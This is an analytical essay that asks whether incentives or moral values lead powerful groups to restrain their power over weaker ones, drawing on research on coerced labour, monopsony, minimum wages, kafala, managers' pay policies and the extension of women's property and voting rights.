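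Within three weeks in January 2026, the American president used force against Venezuela and ruled it out against Greenland. His values can hardly have changed in between, and neither target could have stopped the American armed forces. But force against Greenland would have threatened an alliance, large trading relationships and share prices, and the United States already had wide military rights on the island by treaty. Venezuela had few allies that could do the United States comparable harm, and its government would not willingly have given Washington the same control over its oil. Voters' values probably mattered too, since many Americans who would have been appalled by an attack on Denmark felt no such loyalty to Maduro.

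## Employers and low-wage workers

A cleaner or farm labourer can do far less harm to an employer than Denmark's allies could do to the United States, yet most employers today pay their workers and let them leave. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) note in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that most labour transactions in history instead relied on force or the threat of it, from ancient Greece and Rome to the mines of Spanish America. Feudal labour was the main form of employment in Europe outside the cities until the nineteenth century.

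### When coercion pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky studied when a selfish employer would rather threaten workers than compete for them. In their model, an employer faces a worker who has no savings. He decides how much to spend on "guns", which are anything that makes refusing the job worse for her, such as armed guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly judges. At the same time, he offers her a contract that sets a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, she gets her outside option minus the harm the guns do. So if her outside option is worth 30 and the guns reduce it by 10, she will accept any contract worth at least 20 to her. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely.

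Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so a unit of coercion saves him 0.5 on average if the success rate is 50 percent, and 0.8 if it is 80 percent. He adds coercion until the next unit would cost more than it saves. He therefore chooses the level of coercion *g* at which ηχ′(*g*) = *a*, where ηχ′(*g*) is the cost of one more unit and *a* is the worker's chance of success. The factor η depends mainly on law and technology. It is low where slavery is legal and high where the police arrest people who hold workers captive.

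Employers who want more effort therefore coerce more. If the price of sugar rises, a successful harvest is worth more, so the planter wants harder work and gains more from threats. When the worker has a better outside option, the employer in the model uses fewer threats. The worker demands a higher wage for each success, so the employer settles for less effort, and threats save him less.

This model counts against the idea that gains from trade protect the weak. The employer gets the worker's labour by threatening her, so he coerces her more when her labour is worth more. She is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in an ordinary labour market she would usually be better off. Coercion also harms the worker more than it benefits the employer, but he chooses it anyway because he doesn't bear her loss.

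Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely when workers are scarce, because free workers would be expensive. Other historians have credited scarcity with the decline of serfdom in western Europe, where the Black Death left fewer workers and gave them better alternatives. In eastern Europe, population also fell but forced labour spread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use their model to show that scarcity can have either effect. It increases coercion if it raises the value of what workers produce by more than it raises what they could get elsewhere. They think that in eastern Europe scarcity mostly raised crop prices, whereas western serfs had more towns to run to. Workers' alternatives could also collapse without any change in population, for instance if AI reduced the demand for human labour.

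A worker's alternatives also depend on what other employers do, so coercion on one estate makes workers easier to coerce on others. Suppose a runaway has an 80 percent chance of ending up with another coercive employer. In the model, each unit of coercion that employers typically use then lowers her outside option by 0.8/0.2 = 4 units. If the chance is 20 percent, each unit lowers it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 units.

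The model leaves out moral values, but an employer who hates threatening people would behave the same way as one who fears prison. To tell these motives apart, we need cases where the law changed while the employers stayed the same.

### Prison for leaving a job

Under Master and Servant law in nineteenth-century Britain, a worker who quit before the end of a contract committed a crime and could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract usually faced only a civil claim. Employers brought around 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales in the years before Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875.

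Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, compared these prosecutions with changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. When the price of a district's main product rose, employers there wanted more labour, and prosecutions increased. An ironworker could now earn more at another works, so his employer had to either match the offer or threaten to take him before a magistrate, which cost little under the law. After 1875, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions.

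Naidu and Yuchtman also raise a more favourable interpretation of the old law. They found that wages followed the ups and downs of industry more closely after repeal. The threat of prison may have made workers' promises to stay through a boom credible, and employers may have paid them steadier wages in return. In Fearon's terms, the law would have solved a commitment problem. But Christopher Frank describes a sustained campaign against the penalties by trade unions, by Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, and by a few radical solicitors. Employers also used the law to break strikes, which had little to do with steadying wages.

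The statistical evidence is weaker than it first looked. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables, but when they varied the method, the results held in half of their checks. The results were sensitive to controls for events that affected a whole region in a given year, and to a comparison with prosecutions for other offences. That comparison matters because a boom might have made the courts busier in general. The link between booms and prosecutions is still plausible, but it needs support from other cases.

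After emancipation, planters in the American South no longer owned workers, but many states fined employers who tried to hire somebody else's labourer. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu, 2010) found that Black sharecroppers moved less and earned less where these fines were higher. Each planter would have liked to outbid his neighbours for good workers, but planters as a group were better off if nobody could, so they used the law to restrain each other.

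### Paying less without force

Even without force or legal compulsion, an employer can pay a worker much less than the value of what she produces if she has few other employers to go to. Economists call this power monopsony. Suppose a valley has one mill, and each worker adds 20 dollars an hour to its income. The mill can attract 10 people at 10 dollars an hour, 11 people at 11 dollars, and so on, because some live further away or have better uses for their time. It has to pay everyone the same wage.

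With 10 workers, the mill makes 10 × (20 − 10) = 100 dollars an hour. An eleventh worker would add 20 dollars but cost 21, because the mill would pay her 11 and give each of the other 10 an extra dollar. The mill therefore stops at 10 workers and pays them half of what they produce. If several mills competed for the same people, they would bid the wage up towards 20 dollars.

A minimum wage changes the calculation because the mill can no longer save money by keeping its workforce small.

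| Legal minimum wage | Wage paid | Workers hired | Mill's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 84 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 21 | – | 0 | 0 |

With a minimum wage of 14 dollars, the eleventh worker costs the mill only 14 dollars, so it hires her and three more. Pay and employment both rise, and the owner's profit falls. If the minimum wage is higher than the value of what a worker produces, the mill closes.

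A reform in the United Arab Emirates shows how much it matters whether workers can move to other employers. Migrants make up almost the entire private workforce there, and a sponsorship system called kafala tied each of them to one employer. Until 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended needed his old employer's written permission to take a new job. Without it, he had to renew the contract or go home for at least six months. One worker gave a month's notice with his boss's agreement, but when the month ended, the boss still needed him and refused to let him go. From January 2011, workers could move without permission once their contracts expired.

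Contracts ran for three years, so whether a worker's contract ended before or after the reform was largely chance. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang 2016) used this to estimate the effect of the new rule. The 2015 draft, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, reports that real earnings rose by more than 10 percent after a contract expired under the new rule. Firms paid migrants about 56 percent of the value of their work before the reform and as much as 73 percent afterwards. The share of workers who changed employer when their contracts ended more than doubled, but remained below 1 percent a month. Most of those who gained therefore never changed employer, and being able to do so was enough to raise their pay.

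Firms also kept more of their workers, because fewer went home when their contracts ended. The mill example would predict this, since more people are willing to stay at a higher wage. Generosity among employers could have had the same effect only if it had reached each worker in the month his contract ran out. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, less educated workers gained more, perhaps because highly skilled ones could already bargain.

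But the reform hurt would-be migrants. Firms hired fewer of them and paid them less at the start, because recruits who could later leave for a competitor were less profitable. The economist Glen Weyl has argued that the Gulf's restrictions are desirable on balance because they let so many poor people earn several times what they could at home. Someone in Kerala who misses out on a job because of the reform would have reason to agree. Still, the migrants accepted these terms only because a law made without their consent had removed the alternatives, so kafala fits the definition of domination even though they signed their contracts willingly.

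Minimum-wage studies test whether monopsony matters in richer countries. In *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. Other economists disputed the data, and the argument continues. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), a much larger study by Doruk Cengiz and colleagues, examined 138 increases in American states. Jobs paying less than each new minimum were replaced by jobs paying at or just above it, so the total number of low-wage jobs barely changed.

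In *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labour Market Concentration* (2024), José Azar and colleagues looked more directly for monopsony. They found that a higher minimum wage had a more positive effect on employment where a few employers did most of the hiring, and that employment rose in the most concentrated markets. Where many firms compete for workers, it is easier to set the minimum too high. Studies disagree about whether California did so with its 20-dollar minimum for fast-food chains, which took effect in April 2024. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found higher pay and no loss of jobs, while Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that the state lost about 18,000 fast-food jobs.

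The source of the raises matters more here than the exact number of jobs. Many employers could pay more and keep their staff, but did so only when the law required it. It's hard to believe that employers set so many wages at exactly the legal minimum because they thought it was fair.

### Where enforcement is thin

A minimum wage does little for workers whose employers can ignore it. David Cooper and Teresa Kroeger of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to American unions, estimated in 2017 that employers in the ten largest states paid 2.4 million workers less than the legal minimum. These workers, about 17 percent of the low-wage workers the law covered, lost a total of about $8 billion a year. The estimate relies on the pay and hours people reported in a government survey, so some of the apparent violations are probably errors of memory. Nobody has a reliable count, because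 employers who underpay do not record it and workers who complain may lose their jobs.

Forced labour is the extreme case of employers dominating workers. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, including 17.3 million who worked for private employers outside the sex trade. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quoted an earlier estimate of 12.3 million, but the methods differ too much to tell whether forced labour increased. In 2024, the organisation estimated the yearly profits from forced labour at 236 billion dollars.

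The most common method of coercion in the 2022 estimates was withholding wages. A worker who is owed three months' pay loses it by leaving, so the debt makes leaving harder, as guns do in the model. Wage theft can therefore become forced labour without violence. Adult migrants were more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labour. This fits the model, since migrants often have worse alternatives and less access to courts, but employers may also care less about foreigners.

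### What people think is fair

Employers do not always take as much from workers as the law and the market allow. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a hypothetical small photocopying shop whose one employee earned $9 an hour. Unemployment had risen, and similar shops had started hiring good workers at $7. Eighty-three percent of respondents said it would be unfair for the owner to cut the employee's pay to $7, but 73 percent found it acceptable to hire a replacement at $7 if the employee left.

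Respondents evidently thought the employee was entitled to the wage she already had, not that the job should pay 9 dollars. Such a norm does little to protect people who change jobs often, as many low-wage workers do. Respondents were also judging an imaginary shop, and most did not have to pay employees themselves.

Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union officials and others in the north-eastern United States during the slump of the early 1990s for *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999). Plenty of unemployed people would have worked for less, but few firms had cut pay. Managers told him that a cut would insult their staff, who would work less carefully and leave when business recovered. Many preferred layoffs because the resentful workers would no longer be at the firm. In short-term and part-time jobs, where morale mattered less to the firm, employers were more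 willing to hire newcomers at lower pay.

On this account, it is the workers' moral values that restrain the employer. Even a completely selfish manager would avoid pay cuts if he expected them to cost more in lost effort than they saved in wages. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe tested whether pay cuts reduce effort. They hired people who expected 15 euros an hour to catalogue books in a German library, then told some of them on arrival that they would get 10. Those workers produced over 20 percent less than people who received the expected wage. Another group received 20 euros and did not work any faster. So a firm can profit from not treating workers unfairly, but it may not profit from being generous.

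### Managers with business degrees

If employers share profits with workers only because it is profitable, a new manager with different values should have no reason to stop. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) tested something close to this in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*. They compared firms in the United States and Denmark that appointed their first chief executive with a business degree with similar firms that never had one. Both groups were subject to the same labour laws, and their pay had followed the same path before the appointments.

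Within five years, pay was about 6 percent lower in the American firms and 3 percent lower in the Danish ones than it would otherwise have been. Low-wage workers lost somewhat more than others. The firms became more profitable, with return on assets rising by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. But sales, investment and employment did not grow faster, so the new managers had not made the firms more productive.

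A board might hire a business graduate because it already plans to hold down wages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and found similar results. They also used the fact that American boards with more business graduates among their outside directors were more likely to choose one as the next chief executive. This method assumes that such boards would not have changed pay for other reasons at the same time. They had not done so before the old chief executive retired, which makes the assumption more plausible.

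When foreign demand for a Danish exporter's products rose for reasons outside the firm's control, managers without business degrees passed on part of the gain to workers. Wages rose by 1.7 percent when value added per worker rose by 10 percent. Under managers with business degrees, wages did not rise. When foreign demand fell, both kinds of manager behaved alike.

That difference fits Bewley's interviews well. The new managers generally let pay grow more slowly instead of cutting it. Workers notice and resent a pay cut, but few know how large a raise another manager would have given them. Fear of bad morale may therefore explain why both kinds of manager avoid pay cuts, while whether they share unexpected gains seems to depend more on what they believe.

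If sharing profits with workers had paid for itself through morale, output should have fallen when the sharing stopped, but no fall showed up within five years. Workers did become more likely to leave, by 4.4 percentage points in the United States, and the highest-paid left most often. The firms replaced them with people of similar education and earnings. Acemoglu and colleagues allow that the new managers may have improved some things while damaging cooperation, so that the two effects cancelled out. Even so, profits rose, so the older way of paying people apparently cost the owners money, at least over this period.

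It is less certain that the older managers acted from concern for their workers. They were mostly spending the shareholders' money, and a manager may raise wages simply to avoid arguments. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, found some support for this. When American states made hostile takeovers harder, managers had less to fear from shareholders. Wages rose, while productivity and profits fell.

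The evidence that business schools change values is indirect but fairly good. The schools have long taught that a manager's duty is to the shareholders, and the new managers wrote more about shareholder value and lean companies in their annual reports than their predecessors had. Danish managers with degrees only in economics did not have a similar effect on pay. In a 2022 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also used the influence of role models on students' choice of subject to separate the effect of the training from differences in who chooses it. They concluded that the training made the difference. These managers may well have believed they were doing right by the owners, so moral conviction in the powerful doesn't necessarily help the weak.

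The effect was smaller in Denmark, even after the researchers adjusted for the smaller size of Danish firms. About 70 to 75 percent of Danish workers belonged to unions, and collective agreements covered more than 80 percent. Differences between the firms may explain part of the difference in effect, but strong unions probably also limit how far managers can act on their beliefs.

### The three tests applied to employers

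Employers in Britain and the Emirates responded to new laws within a few years, faster than moral values usually change. Employers also respond to the labour market. *Wage Theft in a Recession* (2021), by Janice Fine and colleagues, found that American minimum-wage violations rose with unemployment after the crash of 2008, when workers had fewer other jobs to go to. Daniel Galvin's *Deterring Wage Theft* (2016) found that violations fell in states that made employers repay three times what they owed, provided the state also enforced the rule.

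The managers study is the best evidence that moral values matter, because pay changed with the manager's training while the law stayed the same. But the effect was only a few percent of wages, much less than the wage gap that monopsony created in the Emirates, and shareholders bore most of the cost of the earlier, more generous pay. The repeal of Master and Servant law is harder to classify. Members of Parliament may have come to see prison for quitting as unjust. But Parliament had also given the vote to many urban working men in 1867, eight years before the repeal, so these men now helped elect its members.

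Anna Stansbury calculated in 2021 that obeying the minimum-wage and overtime laws is cheaper for a typical American firm than breaking them only if the firm expects at least about an 80% chance of being caught. Enforcement is probably much weaker than that, yet most low-wage workers report legal pay. Some employers must be obeying because they think they should. Others have to pay more than the minimum to find staff, or worry that an underpaid worker will quit or tell others.

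These pressures are weakest where workers are afraid to complain. In 2008, Annette Bernhardt and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York for *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers*. Unauthorised immigrants were more than twice as likely as workers born in the United States to have been paid less than the minimum wage in the previous week. Some of the gap arose because the two groups worked in different trades. But more than half of the unauthorised immigrants had been paid at least the minimum.

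## Men's extension of legal rights to women

In 1860, a woman who worked in an English cotton mill could look for a better wage once her contract ended. But if she was married, her husband owned whatever she earned under coverture, a doctrine of English common law that treated husband and wife as one legal person and let the husband act for both. He could sell her possessions, manage her land and keep the rent. She could not sign a contract or sue anybody without him, and if they divorced, which was rare, he kept the children. Single women had nearly the same economic rights as men but lost them when they married.

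Brides generally agreed to marry, as migrants agreed to work in the Emirates, but men alone had made the law that set the terms of marriage. Leaving a marriage was also very hard. Doepke and Tertilt (2009) point out in *Women's Liberation* that a wife who sued for separation faced extreme financial hardship and often lost all contact with her children.

Men gave up much of their legal power over their wives during the nineteenth century. In England, an act of 1839 let separated mothers apply for custody of children under seven. The Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882 gave wives control of their earnings and then of their other property. American states began to pass similar laws in the 1840s.

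| Country | Wives gain control of earnings or property | Women gain the national vote |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1870 to 1882 | 1918, on the same terms as men in 1928 |
| United States | 1846 (Massachusetts) to 1980 (Louisiana) | 1920 |
| Germany | 1900 | 1918 |
| France | 1907 (earnings only) | 1944 |

In nearly all these places, only men could vote for the legislators who passed the property laws. Economists often argue that elites share power because they fear revolution, but Doepke, Tertilt and Voena (2012) observe that this explanation usually does not fit women's rights. Wives resembled the small country in Fearon's model that would accept any offer because it could not fight, yet men offered them more than nothing. One reason may be that the men who voted on these laws had female relatives, including mothers and, in many cases, wives and daughters.

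### What men stood to gain

Doepke and Tertilt argue that a man wants no rights for his own wife but wants rights for other men's wives, because those wives will include his daughters.

Suppose the law lets a husband divide the family's income as he likes, and he keeps 80 of every 100 and gives his wife 20. An equal law would give them 50 each, so he would lose 30. But he also has a son and a daughter, who will marry into other families. Under the old law, his son will have 80 and his daughter 20, while under the new one each will have 50. The daughter would gain the same 30 that the son would lose, but it matters more to her because she has less. The father therefore wants equality for his children's generation, though he would rather keep his own privileges.

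His vote depends on how much his children matter to him. Leaving out the number of children, which is the same under both laws here, the model gives his well-being as

log(*c*ₘ) + *σ* log(*c*𝒻) + *γ* × (his children's average well-being).

Here *c*ₘ and *c*𝒻 are what he and his wife consume, *σ* is the weight he gives to her consumption, and *γ* is the weight he gives to his children. A man with *σ* = 0.25 would choose the 80-to-20 split. If men and women care equally about their children, this man votes for equal rights when *γ* is above about 0.46. A man who gives his children no weight always votes against equal rights.

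Doepke and Tertilt argue that reform came when it did because education became more valuable. Fathers' love for their daughters can't explain the timing, since it had presumably existed for centuries. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about how well their children do, and cite studies in which women who controlled the household's money spent more of it on children. Wives with more power would therefore pay for more schooling.

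This gives a father two further reasons to support reform. His daughter's children will be better educated if his son-in-law cannot decide alone. His own children will also marry better-educated people, because mothers in other families will have had a say in their children's schooling. As the return to education rises, these benefits grow until they outweigh his loss of power at home, provided that men care more than a third as much about their children's welfare as women do.

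The timing fits this explanation. The average American woman had almost seven children at the start of the nineteenth century and about 3.5 by 1900. The share of English children aged five to fourteen who attended school rose from under 10 percent in 1850 to about 70 percent at the turn of the century. Campaigners also linked women's rights to children's education. A New York merchant told a House of Commons committee in 1868 that since his state had changed its law, he had noticed women sending their children "almost universally to school". Among articles in *The Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share that also mentioned education rose from 23 percent in 1840–1869 to 41 percent in 1870–1899.

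But much else changed in England and America in those decades, so the timing doesn't show that education was the cause. Arguments about children may also have been the most likely to persuade male legislators, whatever the motives of the people who made them. And as Doepke and Tertilt admit, many people in these debates thought the laws would affect only a few women with irresponsible husbands, whereas in the model every husband gives up power.

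Another objection, from Fernández (2011) in *Women's Rights and Development*, is that if men wanted other people's children to be better educated, they could simply have made schooling compulsory, and in this period they did. Doepke and Tertilt reply that schools and parents reinforce each other, so a mother's influence becomes more valuable when the state builds schools.

Fernández explains the change through inheritance rather than education. Under coverture, money that a father gives his daughter goes to her husband, who may spend it on himself, so coverture works like a tax on the father's gift. He loses more from it as families grow richer and have fewer children to share the inheritance, until he prefers to give up his power over his own wife.

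She tested this on American states between 1850 and 1920. Wives gained control of their property and earnings sooner in states with smaller families. A state with 0.12 fewer surviving children per woman was about 12 percentage points more likely to have granted both rights. The link held when she compared each state with itself over time. States with Spanish or French legal traditions, which already treated property acquired in marriage as joint, reformed later. The model predicts this too, since fathers there had less to fear for their daughters.

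Wealth, however, had no reliable effect once she controlled for permanent differences between states. Louisiana and Arizona also differed from Massachusetts in many ways besides marriage law. The result for family size is stronger, but couples may have had fewer children because their views of wives had already changed, and that change in values could also have produced the reforms.

*The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, by Geddes and Lueck (2001), explains these rights by husbands' financial interest rather than fathers' love. A wife who will not own what she earns has little reason to learn a skill or run a business well. Her husband can tell her to work, but he can't easily check how well she does a complicated job. As cities grew and skilled work paid better, a husband could end up richer by letting his wife keep what she earned.

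Existing legal exceptions to coverture fit this idea. Some colonies let sailors' wives trade on their own account, since husbands at sea could not supervise them, and a London custom let some married women run businesses independently. Geddes and Lueck also found that states with bigger cities, more wealth and more girls in school were more likely to pass both property laws.

However, Fernández calculated that fewer than 3 percent of white married women in their thirties were in the American labour force in 1880. The effect of wealth also disappeared when she took family size into account. A more basic problem is that a man who could profit from his own wife's independence could often arrange it privately. One historian studied 638 South Carolina marriage settlements from 1785 to 1830, many of which let the wife control property. Such a man had no obvious need for a law that bound every other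 husband, but a father worried about his future son-in-law did.

Two of the three accounts depend on a narrow moral value, although economists usually present all three as stories about male self-interest. In those two, a father wants to protect his daughter from a bad husband because he cares about her for her own sake, though he need not care about women in general. On these accounts, men already had this feeling, and the change was in how much they had to give up to act on it.

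### Winning the vote

Votes for women threatened men in a different way, because women could use them to change any law. In *Women & the Vote*, the political scientist Dawn Teele (2020) distinguishes several routes to women's suffrage. A colonial power or an occupier imposed it in 28 percent of the countries that adopted it. Other countries gave men and women the vote together, or did so in a new constitution after a dictatorship. In the largest group, about 44 percent, some men could already vote, and their representatives had to decide whether to extend the vote to women.

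Teele argues that politicians in this last group acted when two conditions were met. A party with the power to change the law had to face serious competition and expect women to support it. Women also had to be organised, because a movement showed politicians which women wanted the vote and could help bring those women to the polls. Suffragists lobbied legislators, marched and collected mass petitions, a method that British opponents of the slave trade had used a century earlier.

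Canadian politicians behaved much as this account predicts. In 1917, Prime Minister Robert Borden faced an election over conscription. His government gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters, who were likely to want reinforcements for men at the front, and took it away from many immigrants from enemy countries. It extended the vote to most other women the following year. In Quebec, the Liberals began to support women's suffrage around the 1939 election, when they hoped to gain from supporting it.

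The same calculation explains why some early reforms were selective. In 1918, Britain gave the vote only to women over thirty, most of whom had to meet a property qualification or be married to a man who did. Teele suggests that conservative parties agreed to such reforms on condition that the new voters would not harm them. In 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, left-wing, centrist and right-wing leaders presided over reform in nearly equal numbers, so it did not depend on progressive governments. In Chile, conservatives believed that the Catholic Church could count on women's votes.

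Politicians sometimes risked little by giving women the vote. Wyoming Territory passed the first full women's suffrage law in the United States in 1869, as Helton recounts in *Woman Suffrage in the West*. Men there outnumbered women about six to one, so they could share the vote without losing control of elections.

Teele's theory best explains the timing of women's suffrage. It explains less completely why a movement succeeded, because nobody has good figures on the size of suffrage movements across countries and over time. Turkey's government gave women the vote in the 1930s without a large campaign. It is also easy to decide afterwards that a party must have expected to gain from women's suffrage. A party that enfranchised women against the wishes of its male supporters could have lost more votes than it won, so politicians' calculations must have depended partly on what ordinary men would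 tolerate.

New York's male voters rejected women's suffrage in a referendum in 1915 and accepted it in 1917. Teele credits the change in New York City to organisers who worked precinct by precinct. Volunteers could canvass a great many voters in two years, but that is a short time for a deep change in moral values.

### Two votes by Swiss men

Swiss men had to vote on women's suffrage because a change to the federal constitution needs a referendum. On 1 February 1959, 67 percent of those who voted rejected it. On 7 February 1971, 66 percent accepted it. Few other countries have such a direct measure of how men's willingness to share political power changed.

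An ordinary man voting in secret had no seat to defend, so a party's hope of winning women's votes cannot explain his choice. He was also giving up about as much electoral influence in both years, because women would make up roughly half the electorate. If his interests stayed much the same, he may have changed his mind about women's rights.

Swiss men knew more about the effects of women's suffrage in 1971, when they approved it nationally, than in 1959, when they rejected it. By the end of 1970, nine cantons had let women vote in their own elections, and men elsewhere could see that this had not destroyed marriages or governments. A man who had opposed suffrage because he expected disorder could change his vote without changing his values. Some voters may also have found their country's position embarrassing. In the late 1960s, the government considered signing the European Convention on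 Human Rights with a reservation about women's suffrage, which provoked protests. But because the ballot was secret, embarrassment would have had little effect on a man unless he identified with his country's reputation. Some of the men who voted in 1959 had died by 1971, and younger men had joined the electorate, so it is unclear how many individuals changed their minds.

In the small Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men still decided cantonal matters by a show of hands in the town square. After decades of efforts to persuade them to let women take part, they refused again in April 1990. That November, the Federal Supreme Court ruled that women must be admitted, relying on an equality clause that Swiss voters, by then including women, had added to the constitution in 1981. Women took part in the next assembly.

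Swiss marriage law raises doubts about the economic models. Until 1988, the husband was legally the head of the household, managed most of the couple's property and could object if his wife wanted a job. By then Switzerland was rich, families were small and education was valuable, conditions that in these models should lead fathers to support reform. But when voters approved an equal marriage law in 1985, with 55 percent in favor, surveys suggested that most men had voted against it and that it passed because of women's votes. Swiss wives had never been as powerless as English wives under coverture, so their fathers may have felt less urgency. Even so, Swiss women seem to have gained these economic rights through their political rights, whereas in England the economic rights came first.

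### Daughters and neighbours

If fathers support women's rights for their daughters' sake, men with more daughters should support those rights more. A child's sex is mostly luck, so comparing men with the same number of children comes close to an experiment. Washington (2008) made this comparison in *Female Socialization* for members of the United States House of Representatives from 1997 to 2005. Each additional daughter made a legislator more likely to vote liberally on women's issues, particularly reproductive rights. In an earlier version of the paper, Washington reported that voters' preferences did not account for the result, which suggested that legislators were acting on their own beliefs.

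Washington thought that raising daughters increases a parent's sympathy for women, which would be a change in moral values. But a legislator might just as easily want to protect his own daughter's choices and care no more than before about other women's. Separating these explanations would require votes on matters that could not affect his daughter, such as protection for women in another country.

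The result has not held up well. In *Family Ties?* (2019), Mia Costa and colleagues found no such effect between 2007 and 2017 and thought that growing party loyalty might have overwhelmed it. In *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (2023), Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues examined twenty Congresses, starting in 1981. If party loyalty had hidden the effect, it should have been larger in the less partisan 1980s, but it wasn't. They could reproduce Washington's finding, but daughters made a positive difference only in the years she had studied. In a separate study, described in Government Executive's *Having a Daughter Won't Make You Vote Democratic (or Republican)* (2014), Adam Glynn and Maya Sen found that judges with daughters decided gender cases in a more feminist way than judges with only sons. That result may be sound, but it concerns a small group.

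Fernández cited Washington in support of her model, as did Doepke and Tertilt for theirs, so both models have lost a piece of evidence. That evidence was never decisive, because American daughters in 1981 already had most of the rights their great-grandmothers lacked, and a father had less to gain from one more vote for women's rights.

Men may also hold back because of what they think other men believe. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) with 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about thirty from the same parts of the city. In a private survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man then chose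 between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

Among the men who had heard the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not heard it. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. More of the informed men's wives had also been to interviews. The share of wives who had such jobs differed only slightly between the two groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

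The information mainly changed how a husband expected his neighbours to judge him, and didn't cover wages or women's rights, so the most likely explanation is a cultural incentive. Some men may instead have taken their neighbours' approval as a sign that the practice was right or safe. Either way, the experiment shows how a restriction can last after most of the people who enforce it have privately stopped believing in it. The information worked only because most of the men already approved of the practice, and if most had objected, learning this would probably have discouraged them.

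Saudi Arabia was expanding women's legal rights at the same time, but male voters had no say in it. The government let women drive in June 2018 and the next year let women over 21 obtain passports without a guardian's permission. It wanted more women in paid work as part of its economic plan. Respect for women's rights is an unlikely motive, because the government arrested several of the women who had campaigned against the driving ban weeks before lifting it.

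### Afghanistan and the gap between law and practice

Rights can also disappear quickly. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution promised equality between men and women and reserved about a quarter of the seats in the lower house for women. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. Within weeks the new government reopened secondary schools for boys only. In December 2022 it closed the universities to women and barred them from working for aid organisations.

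These bans kept trained women out of an economy that was already collapsing, and foreign governments cited the bans in refusing to recognise the Taliban. Some Taliban officials wanted the schools open. In January 2025, the deputy foreign minister, Sher Abbas Stanikzai, publicly called the ban unjust, and soon afterwards left the country. The supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, kept it in place because he believed Islamic law required it, though most Muslim governments disagree. His moral convictions were therefore a cause of domination, and the economic and diplomatic losses were not enough to make him lift the ban.

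Most Afghan men do not seem to share his view. In a UN Women survey published in 2025, about nine in ten Afghan adults said girls should be able to continue their schooling. This support did not protect the girls, because the men who held it could not vote the government out or safely defy it.

Elsewhere women often have fewer rights in practice than in law. In the 2024 edition of its index *Women, Business and the Law*, the World Bank estimated that women had on average 64 percent of the legal rights of men when it counted childcare and protection from violence. Countries had set up fewer than 40 percent of the systems needed to put equal rights into practice. For example, 98 of the 190 economies had laws on equal pay for work of equal value, but only 35 required employers to report pay or had another way to enforce those laws.

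In an older example, Turkey replaced religious family law in 1926 with a code based on Switzerland's. Doepke and Tertilt report that women's position improved in the cities but changed little in the countryside, where families kept their old roles. They suggest that rural men had little reason to obey or enforce the new rules because they had little to gain from them. Rural men may also have thought the rules were wrong. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the Turkish evidence does not show which is correct.

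### The three tests applied to women's rights

Political parties responded most clearly to changed incentives. Canada's government enfranchised soldiers' relatives just before a difficult election, and Quebec's Liberals dropped their opposition when they thought women's votes would help them. Education and family size changed over generations, and values may have changed with them, so these trends are weaker evidence that men extended rights to women out of self-interest.

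The Swiss votes are the best evidence of a change in values. Men voted by secret ballot to give up half of their electoral power, when no army or court was forcing them. Part of the change may have come from learning that women's suffrage did no harm, but they still had to be willing to give up power. That required at least some respect for women's claim to equal treatment, since a purely selfish man would have kept his privilege.

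Afghanistan shows what can happen when enforcement ends, but it is an imperfect test of whether men had internalised the earlier laws, because the men who had governed under those laws lost power to the Taliban, who had never accepted them. In a better test, the penalties would end but the same men would stay in power. Long-established democracies do not provide such a test, because women there now vote, sit on juries and serve as judges, so men who wanted to take away women's rights would first have to overcome their opposition.

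## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery

If moral values ever led a powerful country to give up something it could have kept, the most likely case is Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, began freeing some 800,000 people in its colonies in 1834, and spent decades trying to stop other nations' slave ships. Hardly any British voter had a relative among the people enslaved on Caribbean sugar plantations, whereas a father who voted for married women's property rights could expect his own daughter to benefit.

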